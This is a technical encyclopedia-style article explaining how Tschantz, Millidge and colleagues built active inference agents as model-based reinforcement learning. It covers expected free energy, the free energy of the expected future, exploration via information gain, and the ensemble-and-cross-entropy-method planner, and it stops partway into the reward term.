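# Active inference as model-based reinforcement learning in the work of Alexander Tschantz and colleagues

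## Active inference and reinforcement learning before these papers

In 2019 and 2020 Alexander Tschantz, then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, and colleagues at Sussex and Edinburgh built agents that learn standard control tasks by active inference. In this theory from neuroscience, agents perceive, learn and act to maximise the evidence for a model of the world that is biased towards what they prefer. Nearly all earlier programs built on the theory had handled only small problems with few possible states, so nobody knew how well it would work on the harder tasks of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The new agents made it possible to test this, and they shared most of their parts with model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to choose actions.

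*Scaling active inference* (2019), by Alexander Tschantz, Manuel Baltieri, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley, described the first of these agents. They posted it in November 2019, and it appeared the next year at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN), held in Glasgow on 19–24 July 2020 according to the University of Sussex's page *Alex Tschantz*. Beren Millidge, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, joined Tschantz, Seth and Buckley for the second paper, *Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference*, which came out as a preprint in February 2020. It replaced the usual active inference score for plans with a new one, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). Tschantz and Millidge wrote the code and produced the results. A version by Tschantz and colleagues followed for the workshop "Bridging AI and Cognitive Science" at ICLR 2020, a large machine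 learning conference. Millidge later thanked the Sussex group for hosting him for a year in his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). Tschantz went on to work at the company VERSES AI and is among the inventors on its patent, Petersen, Heins and colleagues' *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (2025).

### Reinforcement learning and exploration

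A reinforcement learning problem runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment passes to a new state with a probability that depends on both. The agent also receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Its task is to find a way of acting that maximises the expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

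where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often the agent cannot see the state itself and has to work from observations $o_t$ that carry partial information about it, such as a camera image.

Reinforcement learning methods differ in what the agent learns. In *Active inference*, a comparison of active inference and reinforcement learning, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) describe model-based methods as those that learn the dynamics of the environment and use them to work out how to act. Model-free methods estimate a good way of acting directly from recorded experience. A model-free agent doesn't need to predict the effects of its actions, but it tends to need a lot of practice. A model-based agent can test plans in its model before it acts, which reduces the practice it needs, though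 the plans are only as good as the predictions. In 2019 Tschantz and colleagues warned that deterministic models, which include no measure of their own uncertainty, are prone to bias and can overfit when data are scarce.

Both kinds of agent face the problem of exploration, which a task called Mountain Car shows in a simple form. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it must first climb the opposite hill to gain momentum. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the action is a single number, the push on the car. In the setting that Tschantz and colleagues used in 2020, the car earns a reward of one at the goal and zero everywhere else. An agent that judges plans by reward alone has no basis for choosing between them until it has reached the goal at least once. Random pushes mostly cancel out and leave the car near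 the bottom of the valley, so reaching the goal for the first time may take a long time.

The oldest remedy is to make some actions random. In an "ε-greedy" scheme, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one, which helps little in Mountain Car for the reason just given. Another remedy is to add a bonus for novelty to the reward. This can work well, but the designer has to choose the bonus and its weight relative to the reward, and some choices work badly. A bonus for prediction error keeps drawing the agent to a source of pure noise (the standard example is a television showing static), because the agent never learns to predict it.

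### Perception, surprise and preference

Active inference starts with perception and adds action later. The agent has a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states, observations and actions are related. Without actions, the model is a joint distribution $p(o,s)=p(o|s)\,p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of each hidden state before an observation and $p(o|s)$ is the probability of each observation given that state. After an observation, the agent should use Bayes' rule to update to the posterior $p(s|o)$. This requires computing $p(o)$ by summing over every possible hidden state, which is infeasible when there are many. The agent therefore keeps an approximate distribution $q(s)$ and adjusts it towards the posterior. In this literature, "belief" means only such a distribution.

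To say how close one distribution is to another, active inference uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric. The divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.51, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.37. The order of the arguments therefore matters whenever a KL divergence is used as an objective.

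The agent cannot compute the divergence between $q(s)$ and the posterior, since it does not have the posterior. It can compute the variational free energy,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln q(s)-\ln p(o,s)\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)]-\ln p(o),$$

because the middle expression contains only the agent's own beliefs and its own model. The quantity $-\ln p(o)$ is the surprise of the observation. An observation with probability one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. As the divergence cannot fall below zero, $F$ is never smaller than the surprise, and it equals the surprise when $q(s)$ matches the posterior. Free energy is thus a computable upper bound on how surprising present observations are under the model. Minimising it is a standard technique of approximate Bayesian inference, and machine learning researchers know its negative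 as the evidence lower bound. Learning fits the same mould: Tschantz and colleagues gave the model's parameters, written $\theta$, a distribution of their own, so that learning about the world became inference about $\theta$.

Active inference distinctively encodes an agent's goals as prior probabilities over observations, so the observations the agent prefers are by definition the ones its model makes likely. Tschantz and colleagues (2019) use the example of a blood temperature of 37°C. For an animal whose model makes that temperature likely, a reading of 39°C is surprising. Better inference can sharpen the animal's estimate of how surprising the reading is, but it cannot lower the reading. To avoid surprise, the animal therefore has to act, for example by finding shade or water.

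Active inference treats reward as an observation like any other, to which the agent assigns a preferred distribution. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write that the reward signal in reinforcement learning is part of the environment, while preferences in active inference are part of the agent and go with it into any environment. How deep this difference goes is disputed. A designer can turn any reward function $r(o)$ into a preference by setting the preferred probability of $o$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$, and can convert it back by taking logarithms. Sajid and colleagues, who favour active inference, grant that the distinction is false in this sense, but maintain that matching a whole distribution of outcomes is a different aim from spending as much time as possible in the single best state.

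### Expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent already has. To choose between plans it needs a score for observations that have not yet come. A plan, or policy, is here a fixed sequence of future actions, $\pi=\{a_t,\dots,a_T\}$. (In reinforcement learning a "policy" is more often a rule that assigns an action to every state.) The standard score is the expected free energy (EFE). Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give it, apart from small differences of notation, as

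$$G_\tau(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau,s_\tau|\pi)}\left[\ln q(s_\tau|\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o_\tau,s_\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a future time step, and $o_\tau$ and $s_\tau$ are the observation and hidden state at that step. The distribution $q(o_\tau,s_\tau|\pi)$ is what the agent predicts if it carries out the plan $\pi$, and $q(s_\tau|\pi)$ is the part of that prediction about hidden states. The tilde on $\tilde p$ marks the generative model as biased toward the agent's preferences. A plan's score is the sum of $G_\tau$ over its steps, and lower scores are better.

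The formula becomes easier to read once $\tilde p(o_\tau,s_\tau)$ is split into the preferred distribution over observations, $\tilde p(o_\tau)$, and the posterior over states given an observation. With the agent's approximate posterior $q(s_\tau|o_\tau)$ in place of the exact one, this gives

$$G_\tau(\pi)\approx\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau|\pi)}\left[\ln\tilde p(o_\tau)\right]}_{\text{extrinsic term}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau|\pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s_\tau|o_\tau)\,\|\,q(s_\tau|\pi)\right]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

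The extrinsic term is the expected surprise relative to preferences. It is small when the agent predicts observations that it prefers. If the preferences were derived from a reward function as described above, minimising this term is the same as maximising expected reward over the plan. The information gain is the expected distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. It has a minus sign, so a plan scores better when the agent expects to learn more from it. When the parameters $\theta$ are also uncertain, the formula includes them alongside $s_\tau$, and the information gain divides into a part about hidden states and a part about the model itself. Once the agent has learned that a screen shows only static, watching it yields little information gain of either kind, because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

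Mountain Car shows the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to a reward of one and 0.1 to a reward of zero. It predicts no reward from either idling in the valley or rolling up the far slope, so both plans have an extrinsic term of $-\ln 0.1=2.30$. If the far slope is unfamiliar and going there has an expected information gain of 0.4, that plan scores 1.90, and the agent chooses it because it picks the lowest score. Once the agent knows a plan that is certain to reach the goal, it chooses that plan instead, which scores 0.11.

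Advocates present this as an advantage over hand-made bonuses, because one formula covers both exploring and exploiting and contains no weight between them. But the sharpness of the agent's preferences still affects that balance, much as a weight would. If the preferred probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the sure reward would score 0.60 and the unfamiliar slope 0.40, and the agent would keep exploring. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the precision of the priors plays a role analogous to the weight's.

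EFE normally lies below expected surprise, because it subtracts information gain, which is never negative. The 2019 preprint nevertheless introduced it as an upper bound on expected surprise, by analogy with variational free energy. Millidge and colleagues note that EFE exceeds expected surprise only when the agent's approximate posterior is so poor that its error outweighs the information gain. Pushing down a lower bound on expected surprise does not limit expected surprise, whereas pushing down an upper bound would. The conference version by Tschantz and colleagues drops the inequality from the definition, but its introduction still describes the agent as maximising a lower bound on expected evidence.

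### Why earlier agents stayed small

By 2019 there were two established ways to program an active inference agent, but neither suited reinforcement learning tasks. The first represented continuous quantities with Gaussian beliefs and updated those beliefs by gradient descent on free energy as each observation arrived. It had support as an account of the brain, but it offered no straightforward way to score plans for the future.

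The other version did score such plans, and it was where expected free energy was mainly used. Millidge (2019) called it "tabular" active inference in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*. The agent stores each part of its generative model as a matrix of probabilities, with one entry for every combination of states or of state and observation, and the experimenter usually fills in the matrices by hand. To choose an action, the agent runs the model forward through every possible plan and adds up the expected free energy at each step of the plan.

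Both the list of plans and the tables in this procedure quickly become too large to handle. With three actions, there are 59,049 plans of ten steps and about 3.5 billion plans of twenty. Sajid and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the agent stops evaluating plans that have fallen far behind the leading one, but the agent still has to list them all at the start. If the designer divides the position and velocity in Mountain Car into a hundred intervals each, there are 10,000 states, and the transition table for a single action has a hundred million entries. A simulated running robot of the kind in the 2020 paper has seventeen state variables, and even ten intervals for each would give $10^{17}$ states. Where actions are continuous, as they are for most robots, there are infinitely many plans, so the agent cannot list them. Demonstrations were therefore limited to mazes, simple models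 of eye movements and small grid worlds. Sajid and colleagues ran their own comparison on a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world.

Neural networks offered a solution, because a network can replace a table that is too large to write down. Kai Ueltzhöffer made the first attempt in *Deep Active Inference* (2017). *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) describes his agent as four networks tested on Mountain Car. In 2019, Millidge trained a network to estimate expected free energy directly, without simulating plans, and matched common reinforcement learning methods on three small benchmark tasks, CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. The same year, Ozan Çatal and colleagues added a search over plans and let the agent learn its preferences from examples. All three agents relied on a single best estimate of the model's parameters. Such an agent does not represent its uncertainty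 about its own model, so it cannot seek out experience that would improve the model. Tschantz and colleagues set out to add a representation of this uncertainty.

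## The objective and where its drive to explore comes from

The 2020 agent scores a plan by how far the future it predicts lies from the future it prefers. Tschantz and colleagues define the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) of a plan $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(o,s,\theta|\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,s,\theta)\right],$$

where $o$ and $s$ now stand for whole sequences of future observations and hidden states. The first distribution is what the agent predicts if it carries out the plan, and the second is its biased generative model. The score is zero only when the two coincide. The agent also holds a distribution over plans, $q(\pi)$. The best such distribution makes each plan's probability proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)}$, so plans with lower scores are more likely.

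### How the score splits

To see what the score favours, factor both distributions. The prediction becomes $q(o|s,\theta,\pi)\,q(s,\theta|\pi)$ and the biased model becomes $p(s,\theta|o)\,\tilde p(o)$, so that only the part about observations carries preferences. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s,\theta|\pi)}\left[\ln q(o|s,\theta,\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o)+\ln q(s,\theta|\pi)-\ln p(s,\theta|o)\right].$$

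The agent does not have the exact posterior $p(s,\theta|o)$ and uses its approximation $q(s,\theta|o,\pi)$ instead. The first two logarithms then form one KL divergence and the last two form another, with a minus sign:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)\approx\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s,\theta|\pi)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(o|s,\theta,\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\right]}_{\text{extrinsic term}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s,\theta|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s,\theta|\pi)\right]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

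This is the form in the paper's appendix. Two equations in the main text have sign errors. As printed, one of them describes an agent that avoids information and seeks outcomes it does not want.

The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) has the same information gain term as expected free energy (EFE) but a different extrinsic term. EFE uses the expected surprise of the predicted observations, while FEEF uses their divergence from the preferred ones.

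Factoring the prediction the other way round, into observations first and hidden causes second, gives an exact identity:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(o|\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s,\theta|o,\pi)\,\|\,p(s,\theta|o)\right].$$

If the posteriors are exact, the last term is zero and FEEF equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. Otherwise FEEF is larger. Tschantz and colleagues prove this inequality and use it to connect FEEF to earlier work in reinforcement learning, such as KL control and state-marginal matching, which minimises roughly the same divergence. The proof concerns the agent's own predictions, so a plan with a low FEEF can still turn out badly if the model is wrong.

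### Three plans compared

A small example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely hidden states and two possible observations, which it prefers equally, so $\tilde p(o)=0.5$ for each. It can choose among three plans. "Look" produces the observation that matches the hidden state, "stay" always produces the first observation, and "noise" produces one of the two at random. Every plan has the same expected surprise, $-\ln 0.5=0.693$, because the agent has no preference between the observations.

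| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Entropy of the observation when the state is known | EFE | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Noise | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

EFE is the expected surprise minus the information gain. FEEF also subtracts the fourth column, the randomness that remains even when the agent knows the hidden state. An agent that chooses each plan with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{score}}$ would choose looking 50 percent of the time under EFE, and staying and noise 25 percent each. Under FEEF it would choose looking and noise 40 percent of the time each, and staying 20 percent.

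FEEF thus favours pure noise as strongly as looking, although the agent learns nothing from noise. This is a version of the television problem that information gain was supposed to avoid. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues describe the extra entropy term as a second exploratory term that EFE lacks. They also write that agents using either score will necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour, meaning behaviour aimed at gaining information. That is true of the information gain alone, but the two scores can still lead agents to choose different plans.

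The extra term also has an effect when preferences are not flat. In the Mountain Car example, the preferences are 0.9 for a reward and 0.1 for none. A plan that is certain to bring the reward scores 0.11 under both measures. A plan that brings it nine times in ten, by pure chance, scores 0.33 under EFE but 0 under FEEF, because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly. An agent using FEEF would therefore choose the less reliable plan. That choice is correct if the 0.9 describes how often the agent wants the reward, but a mistake if it is only a way of writing down that reward is good.

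This should not have affected the 2020 benchmark agents. Their reward model predicts a Gaussian distribution with variance fixed at one, so its entropy is 1.42 whatever the predicted reward. The same amount is subtracted for every plan, and FEEF and EFE therefore rank the plans alike. Tests of those agents cannot show that either score is better.

### Free energy alone does not produce exploration

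The February 2020 paper noted in a footnote that FEEF differs from EFE and left their relative merits to later work. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley took up the question that September, beginning with the usual argument for EFE. According to the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, agents act to minimise free energy. Such an agent must expect to keep minimising it, so it should choose the plans that lead to the least free energy in the future. The argument needs a definition of future free energy, and researchers had assumed that EFE was the right one.

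Millidge and colleagues set two conditions for such a quantity. It should compare a posterior with a generative model, as variational free energy does, and it should be an upper bound on expected surprise. They then wrote down the most direct candidate, the free energy of the future (FEF):

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s|\pi)}\left[\ln q(s|o)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\right].$$

This differs from EFE in one place. FEF contains the agent's belief about the state after the observation, $q(s|o)$, where EFE contains the belief before it, $q(s|\pi)$. When the authors split FEF into an accuracy term and a complexity term, the complexity term turns out to be the information gain, now with a plus sign. Since the agent minimises the total, information counts against a plan. The difference between the two scores follows at once:

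$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)-\mathrm{EFE}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s|\pi)}\left[\ln q(s|o)-\ln q(s|\pi)\right]=\text{information gain}.$$

So EFE equals FEF minus the information gain. The drive to explore comes from this subtracted term, which is part of the definition of EFE and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

The paper's appendix qualifies its stronger statement that FEF actively discourages exploration. With exact posteriors, FEF equals the expected surprise, which is 0.693 for all three plans in the example above. Looking adds 0.693 to FEF through the complexity term, but it also makes the observation fully predictable from the state, which subtracts the same amount through the accuracy term. An agent with exact posteriors is therefore indifferent to information for its own sake, which is still enough to support the paper's conclusion.

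"Look" also shows why EFE fails the second condition. "Look" has an expected surprise of 0.693 and an EFE of 0, so EFE is a lower bound on expected surprise here, not an upper bound as in the 2019 preprint.

Millidge and colleagues examined several other derivations of EFE. One starts from expected surprise and inserts the belief $q(s|\pi)$ in the step where FEF uses $q(s|o)$. This produces the right expression inside the average, but the average treats observations and states as independent. To get EFE, one has to assume either that they really are independent, so that observations carry no information about states, or that beliefs are the same before and after an observation. A proof by Thomas Parr, one of the developers of active inference, relies on the second assumption. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, although the derivation was supposed to explain where the information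 gain comes from.

Another defence of EFE is that exploration helps in the long run. As the agent learns, the information gain shrinks towards zero and EFE approaches expected surprise. Tschantz and colleagues accept this as a practical reason to use EFE, but point out that reinforcement learning researchers give the same reason for adding exploration bonuses by hand.

They offered FEEF as the better-founded alternative, partly because it becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives. One objective could then serve for both perception and planning, and they suggest that one could even argue that the free energy principle requires FEEF. But FEF has the same property, since it keeps the terms of variational free energy and only averages them over future observations. The property is therefore not a reason to prefer FEEF, which encourages exploration, over FEF, which does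 not.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, generalises the point into a distinction between evidence objectives and divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make its observations as probable as possible under its preferences, so it minimises expected surprise. With a divergence objective, it tries to make the whole distribution of its observations resemble the preferred one. The two are related by

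$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(o|\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\right]=-\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\left[\ln\tilde p(o)\right]-H\left[q(o|\pi)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A divergence objective thus includes a preference for varied observations. Observations can vary for two reasons. They may depend on something the agent does not yet know, or they may be random in themselves:

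$$H\left[q(o|\pi)\right]=\text{information gain}+\mathbb{E}_{q(s|\pi)}H\left[q(o|s)\right].$$

This explains the whole table. An agent that minimises expected surprise gets no credit for variety. Under FEEF, the agent gets credit for both kinds of variety, which leads it towards exploration but also towards noise. Under EFE, it gets credit only for the first kind. EFE is neither a pure evidence objective nor a pure divergence objective, but it produces more useful behaviour than the more cleanly defined FEEF when an agent should learn about its surroundings.

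The distinction also raises the question of why an agent would aim for its future to match a preferred distribution. Exploration follows from that aim, but an agent could equally well aim for the most preferred outcome every time, as ordinary reinforcement learning assumes. Free energy minimisation does not determine which aim to choose.

### Goals as priors or as likelihoods

Control as inference, like active inference, treats decision-making as a problem of probability. It derives reinforcement learning by inferring which actions an agent took, given that its behaviour was optimal. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference between the two frameworks to where goals enter the model.

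Control as inference adds a yes-or-no variable for each step, which indicates whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is $e^{r(s,a)}$, with rewards scaled so that they are never positive. The logarithm of this probability is the reward, so actions with high expected reward make optimality likely. Goals enter as a likelihood, and the model of the world stays unbiased. Active inference instead builds the goals into the prior over observations, without adding a variable.

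Where the goals are placed affects exploration because it changes how the model factors. With goals in the prior, the biased model is $\tilde p(o)\,p(s|o)$. The score then contains $\ln q(s|\pi)-\ln p(s|o)$, which compares beliefs before and after an observation and averages to minus the information gain. With goals in the likelihood, the model is $\tilde p(o|s)\,p(s)$, which contains no posterior. The score instead compares the states the agent expects with the states its dynamics model predicts. Control as inference sets these equal, because otherwise the agent plans as if it could change the dynamics in its favour. Millidge and colleagues derived a version of active inference with goals in the likelihood. Its objective has no information gain term and, in environments where the agent sees the full state, is identical to that of control as inference.

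In control as inference, exploration comes from a term that compares the agent's choice of actions with a prior over actions. If the prior is uniform, the agent keeps its actions as random as the pursuit of reward allows. This varies its experience somewhat but gives it no reason to go anywhere in particular, so it helps little in Mountain Car. Active inference directs the agent to places where it expects to learn something. In the three-plan example, an agent using control as inference for partly observed environments would avoid noise, because the objective penalises observations that the state does not determine, but it would have no preference between looking and staying.

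The contrast between directed and random exploration is not strict. In active inference, as in the other framework, the term that encourages random actions appears only when the agent learns a rule that assigns actions to states, not when it uses fixed plans. FEEF also brings the two frameworks' models closer, since its agent predicts with an unbiased model and represents its goals with a separate, biased one.

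### The derivations of 2026

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have since found a way to write EFE as a variational free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the agent's model of the future by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. The first favours plans that keep many future states possible, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters. Minimising the free energy of this enlarged model is then the same as minimising

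$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\left[G(\pi)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln q(o,s,\theta,\pi)-\ln p(o,s,\theta,\pi)\right],$$

up to a constant. Here $G$ is EFE, in a version that states preferences over hidden states, and the second term is a cost for moving beliefs away from the unbiased model.

Their experiments both support and answer the 2020 criticism by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley that a plain free energy does not lead to exploration. In a T-shaped maze, one arm holds a reward, and a cue in the opposite direction from the arms shows which one. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. With a plain free energy and no epistemic priors, it never visited the cue and succeeded 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. The priors were not needed in a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, because it came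 across the information it needed while moving around. A version with the epistemic priors and a version with only a correction for planning both succeeded in 89 percent of episodes.

In a third maze, with random transitions, a standard EFE planner visited the cue in only 66 percent of episodes. It plans a fixed sequence of actions, which cannot include a reaction to what the cue reveals, so it undervalues the visit. The new method lets later actions depend on the state, and its agent visited the cue every time. The agents of Tschantz and colleagues use fixed plans, like the standard planner.

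Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replaced the priors with an equivalent set of entropy terms. To the free energy of a model that includes preferences, they add for each step

$$2H\left[q(o_t|s_t,\theta)\right]-H\left[q(s_t|s_{t-1},a_t)\right]-H\left[q(o_t|s_t)\right].$$

They conclude that everything specific to active inference lies in this choice of correction. A proper planner needs one more term, the entropy of its actions given the state, which stops it from assuming lucky outcomes. They tested the combination on RockSample, a grid task in which an agent can check rocks from a distance before deciding whether to collect them. Only the agent with all the corrections checked any rocks, and it earned an average reward of 4.01. The others went straight to the exit for a reward of 1.

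The two papers show that an agent can minimise EFE by variational inference alone, without a separate procedure for scoring plans, so standard methods of approximate inference can be used for planning. They do not show that an agent that minimises free energy has to explore. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the priors to produce EFE, not to represent what the agent plausibly believes beforehand. The priors also depend on the posterior that the agent is still computing, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. Any score for plans can be made part of a free energy by adding a prior proportional to $e^{-\text{score}}$, so the fact that EFE can take this form is weak evidence that it is the right score. The justification for exploring still has to come from somewhere else, such as the better results in the mazes.

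In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) examine what kind of optimisation problem minimising EFE is, rather than how to justify it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the expected return is linear in the probabilities with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. They show that, for a fixed model and a policy that maps states to actions, EFE is also linear in these probabilities except for one convex term, the negative entropy of the states visited. This term produces the drive to explore. Because of it, no fixed reward function can replace EFE. The equivalent reward for entering a state includes a novelty bonus that falls as the current policy makes that state more likely, so the agent must recompute the rewards whenever the policy changes.

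Problems of this type can be solved efficiently, and Milosevic and colleagues give a method whose error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. This guarantee holds only while the model stays fixed. When an agent learns from its own experience, changing its behaviour changes its data, and refitting the model to the new data changes the problem the agent is solving.

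## How the agents learn and plan

To choose an action, the 2020 agent predicts the outcome of each plan it considers, scores the prediction, and searches among infinitely many possible plans. Tschantz and colleagues used neural networks for the predictions and the cross-entropy method (CEM) for the search. CEM samples many plans, keeps the best-scoring ones, and samples new plans around them. The score is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which in these tasks reduces to an extrinsic term for rewards and the information gain about the model's parameters.

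### One cycle of the 2020 agent

The agent begins with one episode of random actions and records every step. It uses these records to train an ensemble of networks that predict how the state will change, plus one network that predicts the reward. Each network has two layers and 400 hidden units.

A transition network takes a state and an action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the change in state, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each state variable. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded changes. For a change $x$ in one variable this is, up to a constant,

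$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma.$$

A small $\sigma$ increases the penalty for errors and a large $\sigma$ raises the second term, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the actual spread of outcomes. The networks therefore also learn how noisy each transition is.

The networks in the ensemble train on different batches of the same data. Their predictions end up similar where the agent has plenty of data and can differ widely where it has little. Tschantz and colleagues treat the networks as samples from the posterior distribution over the parameters $\theta$. This approximation is rough because each network has thousands of weights and the ensemble contains only a few of their possible settings. The authors do not report how many networks they used.

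Once the models are trained, the agent chooses each action as follows:

1. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over plans of 30 steps, with mean zero and variance one for every action.
2. It draws 700 plans from this distribution.
3. It runs each plan through the networks from the current state and adds up the score over the 30 steps.
4. It keeps the 70 best plans and resets the mean and variance of the distribution to match them.
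5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has completed seven rounds.

The agent then carries out the first action of the most likely plan, observes the new state, and plans again from the beginning. In Mountain Car, for example, most of the first 700 plans leave the car near the bottom of the valley. If plans that start by pushing mostly left reach a slope where the networks' predictions differ, many of them will be among the best 70, and the next 700 plans will tend to start by pushing left.

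Choosing one action takes $700\times30\times7=147{,}000$ predicted steps for each network in the ensemble, and a full Mountain Car episode of 200 steps takes about 29 million. The agent examines 4,900 plans per action, however many are possible, so it can handle tasks that the earlier tabular agents could not. But it is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

CEM uses the scores only to rank plans. In theory, the agent should give each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{FEEF}}$, but CEM repeatedly keeps the best tenth of the plans and refits the distribution to them, which drives it towards a single peak. Tschantz and colleagues accept this because the agent only needs to find the peak. A single Gaussian also cannot represent two good alternatives. If pushing hard left and pushing hard right both work, their mean is no push, and the search relies on chance differences between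 samples to settle on one side.

When the episode ends, the agent adds the new data to its records and retrains all the networks from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Tschantz and colleagues found that starting afresh gave more consistent behaviour. Because the models stay fixed during an episode, a place that was informative at the start keeps its high score until the next training, even if the agent has visited it many times.

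### Estimating information gain

To compute the information gain about parameters directly, the agent would have to update its model on every imagined outcome. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Since $q(\theta|s)/q(\theta)=q(s|\theta)/q(s)$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\theta|s)\,\|\,q(\theta)\right]=H\left[\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\,q(s|\theta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}H\left[q(s|\theta)\right].$$

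The expected information gain about the model's parameters is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The agent can compute both from its ensemble of models without retraining them.

In an ensemble of two networks, the gain is 0 if both predict the same distribution, because averaging their predictions changes nothing. If their predictions do not overlap at all, the outcome will show which network is right, and the gain is $\ln 2=0.69$. Two Gaussians of equal width with means two standard deviations apart give a gain of about 0.34. With $B$ networks, the gain at one step is at most $\ln B$.

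Irreducible noise on which the networks agree raises both entropies equally, so it cancels out of the information gain. Suppose both networks predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 in one place, because the outcome there really is that random. The information gain is 0. In another place, each network predicts a variance of only 0.01, but their means are 1 apart. The total variance is 0.26, made up of 0.01 within each prediction and 0.25 between them, and the information gain is almost $\ln 2$. An agent with a bonus for predicted variance would go to the noisy place, while an agent that seeks information would go to the other. Tschantz and colleagues built a variance-seeking agent as a comparison. The protection against noise takes time, because networks trained on a few noisy examples may disagree about the noise until the agent has collected more data.

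The entropy of a single Gaussian has a simple formula, but the entropy of an average of several Gaussians does not. The agent estimates it from the distances between sampled predictions. As Tschantz and colleagues gave it in 2019, the estimate from $n$ samples is

$$H\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(n\rho_i)+\ln 2+C_E,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from sample $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $C_E\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Samples that lie far apart indicate a spread-out distribution, and doubling every distance raises the estimate by $\ln 2$. In this form the estimator suits a single variable. For a state with $d$ variables, the logarithm of the distance should count $d$ times. The estimate can also exceed the true limit. With one sample from each network, it keeps growing as the predictions move apart, although the real gain never passes $\ln B$.

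Adding up the gains over a plan introduces another error, because the agent keeps its beliefs about $\theta$ fixed throughout the sum. If two networks disagree completely at all 30 steps, the sum is $30\ln 2=20.8$. But the agent gains only $ln 2$ in total by learning which network is right, and the first step would already reveal this. The sum therefore overstates the value of exploring, especially for plans that spend many steps in unfamiliar regions.

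### The reward term

The 2020 agent's preference is a Gaussian with variance one, centred on the maximum reward $r^*$ in the task. Its reward network also predicts a Gaussian with variance one, whose mean $m$ depends on the state. The divergence between the two is half the squared shortfall:

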